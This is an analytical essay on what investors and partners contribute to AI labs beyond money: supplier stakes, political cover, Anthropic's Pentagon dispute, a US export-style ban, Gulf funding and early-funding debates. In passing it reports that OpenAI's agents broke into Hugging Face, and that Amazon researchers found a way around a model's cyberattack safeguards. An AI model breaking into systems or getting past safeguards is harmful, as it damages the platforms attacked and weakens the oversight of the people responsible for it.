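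Suppliers know things that other investors don't. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who bought through cloud companies' marketplaces, EconoTimes reports. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore see many of those sales as they happen, and chip makers know how many chips the lab is ordering and whether it pays on time. If a supplier bought shares even though it stood to gain no more orders, other investors should give its decision more weight than a famous venture firm's.

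Some suppliers have shown more confidence through credit than through shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Broadcom agreed in March 2026 to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for its chips. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose much more on those notes than on its $1 billion of shares. Google was more cautious in April, when it promised up to $40 billion but provided only $10 billion immediately and made the rest depend on milestones that include revenue targets. The conditional part is weak evidence that Google expected Anthropic to meet those targets, because Google owes the money only if Anthropic does.

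Outsiders can't easily allow for these conflicts of interest because they can't see them all. In *Adding it Up*, another analysis from November 2026, Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and identified 18 supply and investment relationships. The two companies named each other in only four of them. An investor who doesn't know that a shareholder is also a supplier might give its investment as much weight as a pension fund's.

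Anthropic almost certainly didn't need these seven buyers to fill the offering. By the Sunday before pricing, orders had reached nearly seven times the 825 million shares it had originally marketed, enough to cover all the shares it eventually sold, including the suppliers', more than four times over. Investors often order more shares than they want because they expect to receive fewer, so real demand was lower, but it was probably still high enough to replace $26 billion.

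These orders are the strongest evidence for the replaceability defense, but they don't quite show that other money would have been available without the endorsement of Google, Nvidia and the others. Anthropic had announced the placement on the day it began marketing the shares, so the people who placed the orders already knew who was investing, and some may have ordered because of it.

### When a backer gets into trouble

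If a backer's reputation supports a lab's price, damage to that reputation should hurt the lab. Two of Anthropic's backers provide rough tests.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 while it owned a large stake in Anthropic. The bankruptcy was close to a natural experiment because Anthropic kept the money while the investor's name became an embarrassment. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8% and reports that FTX's bankruptcy estate sold it to institutional investors in 2024 for $884 million, although that sum seems to have covered only part of the stake.

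Anthropic suffered no obvious lasting damage from its association with FTX. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024, and Lightspeed agreed to a $61.5 billion valuation a few months later. The sale of the FTX stake also shows that a shareholder can be replaced. Other investors bought the shares, but their money went to FTX's bankruptcy estate, so they could offer Anthropic little besides their reputations.

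But ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX collapsed, and investors' new enthusiasm for AI could easily have hidden any harm to Anthropic. FTX was also not known for judging AI research, so its backing may never have persuaded many people. And losing an endorsement later is different from never having had it, because FTX's support could have been valuable to Anthropic in early 2022, when the company had few backers, but unimportant by 2024.

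The second test came during Anthropic's public offering. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job after reports about his private life, shortly after Anthropic had filed to go public with Nvidia as a major supplier and prospective shareholder. The Straits Times reports that investors pulled back from Nvidia but not from Anthropic. Orders rose from six times the shares on offer on November 12 to nearly seven times by November 15, and the final price was above the planned range of $70 to $78.

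That is only weak evidence that Anthropic wasn't relying on Nvidia's prestige. The scandal gave investors no reason to doubt Nvidia's judgment of AI companies or its ability to deliver chips, Nvidia kept its promise to buy the shares, and six other technology companies were buying at the same time. If Nvidia had withdrawn because of something it had learned about Anthropic, the effect might have been much larger.

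### What a lab can do with a higher valuation

A higher valuation lets a lab raise more money for the same share of the company, or the same amount for a smaller share. Anthropic sold 5.7% of itself for $3.5 billion in March 2025 and 6.7% for $65 billion in May 2026, raising almost 19 times as much for only a slightly larger share. If a respected lead investor increases the valuation even a little, the lab benefits in the same way.

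Prestigious shareholders don't automatically make borrowing cheaper for a lab. Broadcom's notes carry interest of 9% a year, rising to 13% for notes issued during a breach of the agreement, and Broadcom settled those terms less than two months after GIC and Coatue had valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Shareholders can make many times their money if a lab succeeds, but a lender gets at most its principal and interest, so it worries more about failure. The interest rate suggests that Broadcom still thought Anthropic might fail, despite its prestigious shareholders.

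Cash and a high share price also help a lab sign computing contracts. Suppliers build data centers and order chips years before the lab finishes paying for them, so they want to know that the lab can raise more money if sales disappoint. SiliconANGLE (2026) expected the proceeds of the public offering to make it easier for Anthropic to finance its infrastructure. More computing power lets a lab train better models and serve more customers, and the resulting sales support its next valuation. A small advantage from an early endorsement could grow with each cycle. A lab that is short of computing power would benefit most, because it may be turning customers away.

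A higher valuation could help or hurt a lab's hiring. A lab that offers a researcher $5 million in stock gives up half as many shares if its valuation is twice as high, and a listed company's shares are easier to sell. But people also join start-ups hoping their shares will multiply in value. Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between September 2025 and November 2026. Another eightfold rise would take it above $12 trillion, so an ambitious researcher might see a better chance of getting rich at a younger lab.

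## Political cover from states, partners and public shareholders

Cash and a high valuation don't protect a lab from a government that wants to restrict it, but a well-connected shareholder might. Such a backer gives a lab political cover in three steps:

1. The backer has access to officials, or standing with the public.
2. It uses that access for the lab, or people know that it could.
3. Officials or critics then treat the lab better than they otherwise would have.

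The cover counts against the replaceability defense only if another investor with the same money wouldn't have brought as much of it.

Political cover is hard to prove. When it works, it may stay hidden, because a regulator who drops an inquiry after a friendly call has no reason to announce it. Publicly known cases therefore probably overstate how often cover fails, so it helps to start with studies of many companies.

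### What political connections are worth

*Politics and Finance*, a research review by Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025), reports that companies with political ties get government contracts, cheaper debt, bailouts, information about policy and lighter enforcement. These ties are usually associated with a higher share price, but they can be costly during political disruption.

*Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) compared 450 politically connected companies in 35 countries with 450 unconnected companies of similar size and industry, usually from the same country. A company counted as connected if a top officer, or a shareholder with at least 10% of the votes, was a head of state, minister or member of parliament, or had close ties to one. Between 1997 and 2002, governments bailed out 51 of the connected companies and 20 of the unconnected ones.

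| Companies compared | Share of connected companies bailed out | Share of similar companies bailed out |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| Connected because a top officer was a politician | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| Connected because a large shareholder was a politician | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| In countries with International Monetary Fund or World Bank loans | 21.1% | 7.4% |
| In other countries | 5.1% | 2.5% |

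Bailed-out companies with political connections were in worse financial shape than those without them, both at the time of the bailout and over the next two years. That makes it less likely that governments were simply rescuing the best companies.

Politicians who own shares are the closest match to a lab's backers, and the difference in bailout rates almost disappears for companies with such a shareholder. Governments bailed out 6 of these 60 companies and 5 of the 60 similar companies used for comparison. Faccio and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect with so few companies, but their main result gives little support to the idea that a powerful shareholder is enough to secure a bailout.

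The result also comes largely from countries in financial trouble. In countries without international loans, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Malaysia alone accounts for 17 of the 51 bailouts of connected companies, and only 10 of the 450 connected companies were American. Faccio and colleagues also left out eight companies whose ties were to foreign politicians, because governments are most likely to help companies connected to politicians at home. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of what a Gulf state's fund can do for a lab in San Francisco.

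Companies can also gain influence through people who seem independent of them. US agencies have to invite public comments before they finalize a rule, and both companies and nonprofits respond. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with gifts from the charitable foundations of large US companies. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the previous year, and their two comments tended to be more alike. When a recent recipient had commented, the agency's explanation of the final rule was closer to the company's comment.

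Some nonprofits may have changed their views for money, or companies may have given to nonprofits that already agreed with them and could then afford to comment. Bertrand and colleagues found that the same company and nonprofit wrote more similar comments just after a gift than at other times, so lasting agreement can't explain the whole pattern. But a company could still have timed its gifts to issues on which the two happened to agree. Either way, an agency that didn't know about the gift would have taken the nonprofit's comment for an independent opinion.

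Secrecy can matter a lot to this kind of influence. In a leaked email about critics of a ban on its weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background". A lab's big investors are usually publicly known, so officials can discount what they say about the lab. A think tank funded by one of those investors might be more persuasive if officials don't know about the funding.

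### Stargate at the White House

In January 2025, the day after returning to office, President Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion over four years on US data centers for OpenAI. Sam Altman appeared beside Masayoshi Son of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle, which sells cloud computing. OpenAI's announcement named SoftBank, Oracle, MGX and OpenAI itself as the first investors, and said the project would secure American leadership in AI and create hundreds of thousands of jobs.

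OpenAI's partners clearly had access to Trump, and he promised to help the project with emergency declarations. It is less clear that he did so because of who they were. A new president who wanted investment and jobs would probably have welcomed any group that offered $500 billion. If so, the political benefit came from the money. Few groups could have offered that much, however, and Ellison's personal ties to Trump would have been harder to replace.

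The launch also helped the president, who could present the investment as an early success. An official who gains from an event like this may later be reluctant to damage the company, even if nobody asks for a favor.

Any goodwill OpenAI had in Washington did not stop California from suing it in November 2026, after the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state blames inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Any backer who tried to prevent the suit failed, but OpenAI's backers may still be useful in Washington, since a state's attorney general doesn't answer to the president.

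### Anthropic's backers and the Pentagon

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic used its relationship with Amazon, one of its investors, to become the first AI company integrated into classified government systems. A pension fund investing the same amount could not have offered that access. But Amazon provided it as a cloud company, through a supply deal, and might have done so without owning any shares.

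The relationship with the Defense Department then broke down. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). At the end of February 2026, the month of Anthropic's $30 billion Series G, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's software. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies from countries the US views as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* (2026).

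The label mattered more than the lost contract, which was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that government contractors would have to stop using Anthropic's technology anywhere in their business. Anthropic replied that he had no legal power to require this.

Some of Anthropic's backers tried to help. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that investors contacted people they knew in the administration, and that Lightspeed and ICONIQ discussed possible solutions with other shareholders. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote a letter expressing concern about such labels, without naming Anthropic. But *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take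 the lab's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth.

Other large backers said nothing in public. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make matters worse, and another said that Anthropic had asked for silence, so public silence is poor evidence that a backer did nothing. Surprisingly, OpenAI was one of the more open defenders. Its national security policy specialist said that the company was working to have the label removed.

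The efforts didn't prevent the label, which the Pentagon had made official by March 6, according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026). Anthropic then had more success in court than its backers had in private, though not consistently. A California judge ruled for the company on March 26, but a Washington appeals court refused in April to pause the designation it was reviewing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). In August a judge blocked the Pentagon's blacklist, and Axios expected the government to appeal. The Pentagon still classified Anthropic as a risk in early September, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026), an AI-written news summary.

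Investors also pressure the lab. Some told Reuters they were frustrated with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for antagonizing Pentagon officials. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would win the company millions of supporters. A large group of shareholders may have many contacts in government but no common message for them.

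OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump cut Anthropic off, and says that this agreement also rules out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both labs, so their standing can't easily explain why the government treated the two so differently. The labs' own conduct is a better explanation. Anthropic had been clashing with the administration since May 2025 over matters such as state AI laws, and the contract terms may have differed more than the companies' descriptions suggest.

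### The warning from Amazon

Three months later, a backer's access did influence an official decision, but the decision went against the lab. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) draws on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved. It reports that Amazon researchers testing Anthropic's new Fable 5 model found a way around its safeguards against cyberattacks, and that Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Jassy mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

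The next day, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. It then banned all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic by then and stood to lose from bad news about it. By the logic of Megginson and Weiss's tests, a warning from Amazon was therefore more believable than praise. Amazon also had interests as a cloud company with many government customers. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask cloud providers about security risks, and declined to discuss the details. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about other labs' models too, so he may not have wanted or expected a ban on Anthropic's models alone.

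Amazon's call was probably not the only cause. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organizations to the 111 they had approved for access to Mythos. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

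The decision left little time for other shareholders to object. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later testified that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. If a few officials can act within a day, one call to the right official may matter more than a long list of respected investors.

Amazon stepped back from the negotiations after raising the alarm. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and Amodei called officials. The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other conditions, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to DW. Fable was available worldwide again on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reports. According to these public explanations, the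 ban ended because the lab made concessions. Other backers may have helped shorten the ban in private, but Herrera and Nolan describe no such help from Anthropic's venture investors or from the state funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi.

Amazon's power to help Anthropic, and later to hurt it, came mainly from its work as a cloud provider. A purely financial investor with the same stake would have had fewer researchers testing the model and perhaps no calls with the White House. A strategic partner is therefore hard to replace, but a lab can't assume that the partner will use its influence in the lab's favor.

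### Gulf money and who gains from it

State investors from the Gulf have attracted more public criticism than most of Anthropic's other backers. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money, The American Bazaar reports, citing CNBC, but in 2025 Amodei told staff in a message that soon leaked that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He conceded that this would "enrich dictators" and called it "a real downside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI is introduced.

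Amodei's stated reason was that Anthropic needed the capital to stay competitive. He might not have told his staff if he had also wanted the Gulf states' political influence, but the financial explanation is plausible on its own. It also weakens the replaceability defense for these investors. Amodei disliked this source of money and expected criticism for using it, so he would presumably have preferred other money on similar terms and seems to have doubted that he could get enough of it. This was before demand for Anthropic's shares greatly exceeded the supply.

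The criticism he expected came after Anthropic published a policy paper in May 2026 that called it essential for the US and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, replied that Abu Dhabi, a repressive monarchy, owns part of the company, and accused Anthropic of a double standard. Biddle would have had much less to criticize if the money had come from a Canadian pension fund. Among people who care about human rights, Abu Dhabi's endorsement may therefore hurt Anthropic more than it helps.

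Biddle's article is one journalist's criticism, and it doesn't show that officials or customers treated Anthropic any worse. Gulf investment also continued. Qatar's state fund, already an investor, joined the $65 billion round that Anthropic announced that May, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. The state funds give commercial reasons for investing, such as Anthropic's lead in selling AI to businesses, which the GIC executive praised. Neither the funds nor the lab has an obvious reason to advertise political motives, so we can't tell from their statements whether any exist.

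A state fund may gain more standing from a famous lab than it gives the lab. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's MGX raised nearly $50 billion for an AI fund and turned to outside investors for the first time. Its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic probably helped convince those investors that it could get into good deals. Anthropic went public in November, and *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported on MGX's gains while an Emirati delegation was seeking closer ties with US companies.

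The timing suggests that the lab gave the fund legitimacy, though MGX also had plenty of its own money and a government behind it. Testing this would require knowing whether the outside investors asked about MGX's stakes in the labs before they joined. If they did, a lab that accepts a controversial government's money may be helping that government raise more money and find new partners. The replaceability defense leaves out this downside too, because it covers only what the investor does for the lab.

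### Pension funds with something to lose

A government may also go easier on a lab if its own citizens would lose money under stricter rules. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest US public pension plans stand to profit from Anthropic. Legislators who ignore a venture firm might listen to the teachers and police officers who rely on such plans.

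Any one lab is probably too small a part of a pension plan's holdings to matter much. Suppose a plan with $100 billion has put 1% of it into a lab, and a new law cuts the lab's value by 20%. The plan loses $200 million, or 0.2% of its assets, which it could easily lose in an ordinary day of trading.

The exposure to AI as a whole is much larger. Seven big technology companies with major AI investments make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of the largest US-listed companies (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). If the same plan kept half its money in that index and those seven companies lost 20%, it would lose about $3.3 billion. A legislator might well hesitate to risk a loss of that size. But no single investor creates this kind of cover, and one pension plan selling its shares in a lab would barely reduce it. The replaceability defense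 is therefore stronger for pension funds than for a partner like Amazon.

Even a large financial exposure doesn't guarantee leniency. California's public pension funds are among the biggest in the country and own shares in large technology companies, yet the state sued OpenAI. The officials who bring lawsuits don't manage the pensions, and a prosecutor can win votes by taking on an unpopular company.

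### Giving the public a stake

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that AI companies pay a 50% levy to the US government in shares, arguing that the public's creative work had made their systems possible. President Trump also spoke of meeting AI executives about "giving back something to the public". His administration had already taken stakes in companies such as the chip maker Intel. Some AI executives have also suggested ways for the public to own part of the industry.

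Zuckerman suspects that the labs may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. If the government owned half of a company worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value when it went public, its stake would be worth $750 billion. A safety rule that reduced the company's value by 10% would cost the government $75 billion on paper. Officials who wanted the money for schools or tax cuts might start to see the rule as too expensive.

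A 50% levy would be very expensive insurance, though, because a lab's existing shareholders would do better to accept any rule that cost them less than half of their holdings. The insurance explanation is more convincing for a small stake, which would cost shareholders little and still let politicians share in the lab's success. A lab could also offer a stake for the reason usually given, that the public deserves part of the gains, and get some protection as a side effect.

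In October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) says the shares could be worth around $100 billion if the company reached a valuation of $2 trillion. At $1.5 trillion, they would be worth about $75 billion. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the fund may focus partly on AI's effects on jobs.

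Corporate giving sometimes has a political purpose. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of donations by the foundations of large US companies may be politically motivated, which is 2.5 times what corporate political action committees contribute each year. We can't infer Anthropic's motives from that average. But a fund of this size could support many of the nonprofits and researchers who advise governments on AI, and they might become less willing to criticize the company even if it never asked them to hold back. Publishing every grant would help officials decide how much weight to give the recipients' advice.

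Public ownership could also lead to stricter control. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose turning the two labs into public agencies if investors abandon them. They expect Congress to supervise the labs more rigorously than venture investors have, and they oppose a generous payout for executives or shareholders. A government that owns half of a profitable lab has a reason to protect the lab's share price. Under Schneier and Sanders's plan there would be no share price to protect, although officials might still defend an agency they had paid to rescue.

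## What investors, refusers and critics have said

Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, is one of the few for which both an investor and someone who refused to invest have publicly explained their decisions. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Wei Dai turned down an invitation to join it. In 2025 they discussed those decisions on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, where Tallinn also debated them with the critic Remmelt Ellen. None of the three knows how Anthropic would have done with different backers. Investors have a reason to play down their influence and critics have a reason to exaggerate it, so the exchange is most informative where someone conceded a point.

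### Why Wei Dai said no

Dai could have invested in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion. He refused because he expected it to add to the danger from AI. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favor.

Anthropic had invited a number of people from effective altruism and the related rationalist community to invest, "apparently to gain such implicit endorsements", in Dai's words. He had also considered whether the company wanted safety-minded shareholders to keep an eye on it. That motive is unlikely because, as he remembers it, people like him would have invested through a special purpose vehicle, a company that pools many investors' money. Its manager, who wasn't known for worrying about AI, would have cast all their votes. Start-ups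 often use such vehicles, though, as Dai acknowledged, and Anthropic may simply have wanted its friends to share in the profits.

Dai's refusal is convincing evidence of what he believed because it was so expensive, but it doesn't show that anyone would have noticed the signal he wanted to avoid sending. A reader later asked whether he regretted it, since he could have done a lot of good with 350 times the money. Dai didn't, partly because he found it hard to identify people he could fund without risking more harm than good.

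Dai first told the story publicly in 2023, about two years after the event. He told it again in response to Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which proposes leaving advanced AI to companies whose shares people around the world can buy. The story supported Dai's objection, summarized in *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, that the proposal would reward early investors for increasing existential risk.

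Another reader thought Dai's money wouldn't have mattered, because the sum was tiny and most investors would never have considered whether he had joined. That is probably true of recent investors. The venture firm Point Nine received Anthropic shares in early 2026, when the lab bought a start-up the firm had backed, and then bought more. Point Nine's *Why We Invested in Anthropic* cites the lab's revenue, which had grown from a run rate of $1 billion to $9 billion in a year, and the number of developers switching to Claude. A venture firm is unlikely to say publicly that it followed other investors, but nobody could have given these reasons in 2021, when Anthropic had no product. The people most likely to care about Dai's opinion then were AI safety researchers deciding where to work.

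### Where Tallinn and Ellen gave ground

Tallinn first defended his investment by arguing that prominent AI founders "have no trouble raising funds". He said that in most of the alternatives he could imagine, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. Ellen objected that the company would have found it harder to start up without Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who also joined the round. Tallinn replied that it would have raised about as much money without them. Ellen then accepted that it could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway, since venture firms were already interested in AI.

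That concession went against Ellen's argument, but it isn't independent evidence, because Ellen made it after hearing Tallinn's account. Anjney Midha's recollection that more than 20 venture firms turned Anthropic down suggests the opposite. Each investor's version also suits him, since Midha looks more perceptive if every other firm declined, while Tallinn looks less responsible if anyone would have invested. The founders' emails to investors would be better evidence than either man's memory.

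Tallinn added that Anthropic might have got a better valuation elsewhere. He meant this as a defense, but it partly undermines the claim that money is all an investor contributes. If the post-money valuation was $1 billion, the round's $124 million bought 12.4% of the company. At $1.2 billion it would have bought 10.3%. If the founders could have had the higher valuation and still chose these investors, they gave up about 2% of their company for something besides money. Tallinn thinks they wanted to keep venture capitalists' profit motive from shaping their early strategy. In that case they gave up the equity for freedom rather than a famous name, but a venture firm with the same money couldn't have given them that freedom.

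Tallinn conceded that it was "plausible that pointing to 'aligned' investors helped with initial recruiting", though he wasn't sure. This may be the most useful remark in the exchange, because Tallinn knew the founders and had nothing to gain from making it. A typical venture firm could have matched his money, but its name would have meant much less to a researcher worried about AI risk.

Tallinn also agreed with Ellen that people can reasonably take an investment as an endorsement. This had given him pause at the time, and he had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who first persuaded him that AI was dangerous. Dai saw the signal as a reason to stay out, but Tallinn still doesn't think it's obvious that the world would be better if he had stayed out too.

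Tallinn also accepted that critics could fairly judge him by the policy he shares with others, as well as by his own choice. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he had noticed that Moskovitz follows a similar one. Suppose ten donors worried about AI each invest in a lab because the other nine would have done so anyway. Each is right about the others, but if all ten had refused, the lab would have had no safety-minded backers to show its recruits. Dai didn't press the point. He suspects that people's beliefs and values differ too much for one person's decision to be much of a guide to anyone else's.

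Ellen also warned that investors find it harder to criticize a company after investing, and suggested that they publish their concerns beforehand, so that engineers could read them before applying for jobs. Another commenter thought a company would shut an openly critical investor out of later funding rounds.

### Tallinn on his own influence

Tallinn is a partial counterexample to that warning, since investing in AI labs didn't stop him from criticizing them. "Plan A failed", he told Semafor in 2023, referring to his attempt to steer AI by investing in the companies that build it. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research. (Anthropic said it doesn't sign petitions.) He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab, but he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work. However,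 investors who keep quiet to protect their access don't give interviews like this one, and Tallinn is rich enough to risk annoying a company.

By 2026 Tallinn said he had even less influence. In April he told the physicist Steve Hsu on Hsu's podcast that each stakeholder had less say as Anthropic grew, and that he had played no direct part in its decision to delay the release of its Mythos model. He didn't think he could make any lab do something it didn't want to do. He had also stayed off Anthropic's board because he thought a seat would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the pause letter.

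These statements warrant some caution because they make Tallinn look less responsible for what Anthropic does. But in making them he also effectively admits that his strategy didn't work, which few investors volunteer. If they are accurate, his influence over the lab faded faster than any benefit the lab got from his name. A researcher who joined in 2021 partly because of Tallinn had no reason to leave when Anthropic stopped listening to him.

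Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, another lab that Tallinn backed early, had once hoped to build a comfortable lead in AI and then use it to make the technology safer. Tallinn said on the podcast that he thinks this plan stopped working once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed. He was acknowledging harm from Anthropic, which he had helped to start, although he says someone else would have funded it.

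### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

A similar dispute began four years before Anthropic's first round, over a grant rather than an investment. Open Philanthropy (2017), a funder that mostly gives away Moskovitz's fortune, recommended a $30 million grant over three years to OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefits to come from a partnership "rather than simply from contributing funding". Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee the lab's work on safety and governance.

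This backer said it could contribute more than money. It also hoped that working closely with a leading lab would make research on AI risk look more legitimate. It didn't discuss whether the partnership would also make OpenAI look more legitimate, or whether the grant would speed up the lab's research.

Open Philanthropy disclosed ties to OpenAI at the end of its announcement that gave readers reason to give the endorsement less weight. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that OpenAI staff had reviewed the page before publication. These ties probably gave Karnofsky unusually good information about the lab, along with personal reasons to think well of it.

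The price of Open Philanthropy's seat on the OpenAI board puzzled some readers. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, considered the theory that Open Philanthropy just wanted to spend $30 million on AI and no other organization could absorb it, but objected that anyone who believed this would have to disbelieve the funder's own explanation. OpenAI may not have been selling the seat. According to a comment in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, apparently from someone with inside knowledge, Sam Altman's attitude was that OpenAI would love to have Open Philanthropy involved but wouldn't mind if it declined.

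An anonymous commenter in the same discussion had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. The commenter thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company and raised its next round before 2019. The commenter also saw almost no chance that OpenAI would never have started, but this is a weak claim because the lab was already more than a year old when Open Philanthropy announced the grant.

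Another commenter asked whether OpenAI would have achieved enough to attract Microsoft's $1 billion before its money ran out. The commenter compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. OpenAI's nonprofit received about $135 million in donations, including about $30 million from this grant. Without the grant, it could have made about 105 draws, with a 65% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵). The extra 30 draws raise that chance to 74%. But if OpenAI could have found $500 million elsewhere, those 30 draws would add only about 0.2 percentage points.

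The grant's effect therefore depends on how easily OpenAI could have replaced the money. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI lab, thought it would have been easy, because investors get excited about small milestones and OpenAI's founding donors had promised up to $1 billion. Little of that money ever arrived, so OpenAI could not have relied on the promise. The point about milestones is more convincing, since OpenAI would have needed to raise only $30 million to replace the grant.

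Later arguments about the grant focused more on people than on money. One defender, writing in 2023, thought it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, but worried that it had served as an implicit endorsement and drawn effective altruists to work at OpenAI. The defender guessed that people with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, while the money had made little difference, but thought that most of them would have worked there without the grant. If they brought AI forward by one year and the grant was responsible for 5% of them, the endorsement would have left the world about 18 fewer days to prepare.

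Whether that was worth it depends on what the board seat achieved. The defender would gladly have accepted a 0.001% faster race in return for an OpenAI that was 5% more focused on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A critic thought a 0.1% faster race might do more harm than the extra focus would do good, but was very unsure. Nobody has measured either effect. The commenter who had talked to Karnofsky reported only that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and added that it is hard to tell what one director changed.

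In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, the board removed Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. Safety-minded directors evidently lacked the power to make his removal last.

### Checking the recruiting claim

Both disputes depend partly on whether a backer's name attracted staff, and outsiders might still find good evidence on this question. One commenter in the Anthropic discussion claimed that most of the company's early talent joined because people in AI safety seemed to endorse it, and that this accounts for a very large part of its valuation. But investors weren't the only people endorsing Anthropic. Prominent figures in AI safety encouraged engineers to apply, and the career advice organization 80,000 Hours has recommended working there.

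Suppose 30 of a lab's first 50 recruits wanted to hear that someone in AI safety approved of it, and 27 of those would have heard it from friends or career advisers anyway. The investors' names would then account for only three of the 30 hires attributable to the AI safety community's approval.

Recruits and investors may also have joined simply because both groups agreed with the founders. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* argues that the company should admit that many of its staff are motivated by the principles of effective altruism, the movement its first investors came from. The post also accuses Anthropic of distancing itself from the movement, probably because the movement has a bad reputation in some circles. If so, the investors whose names reassured recruits in 2021 might put off some people today.

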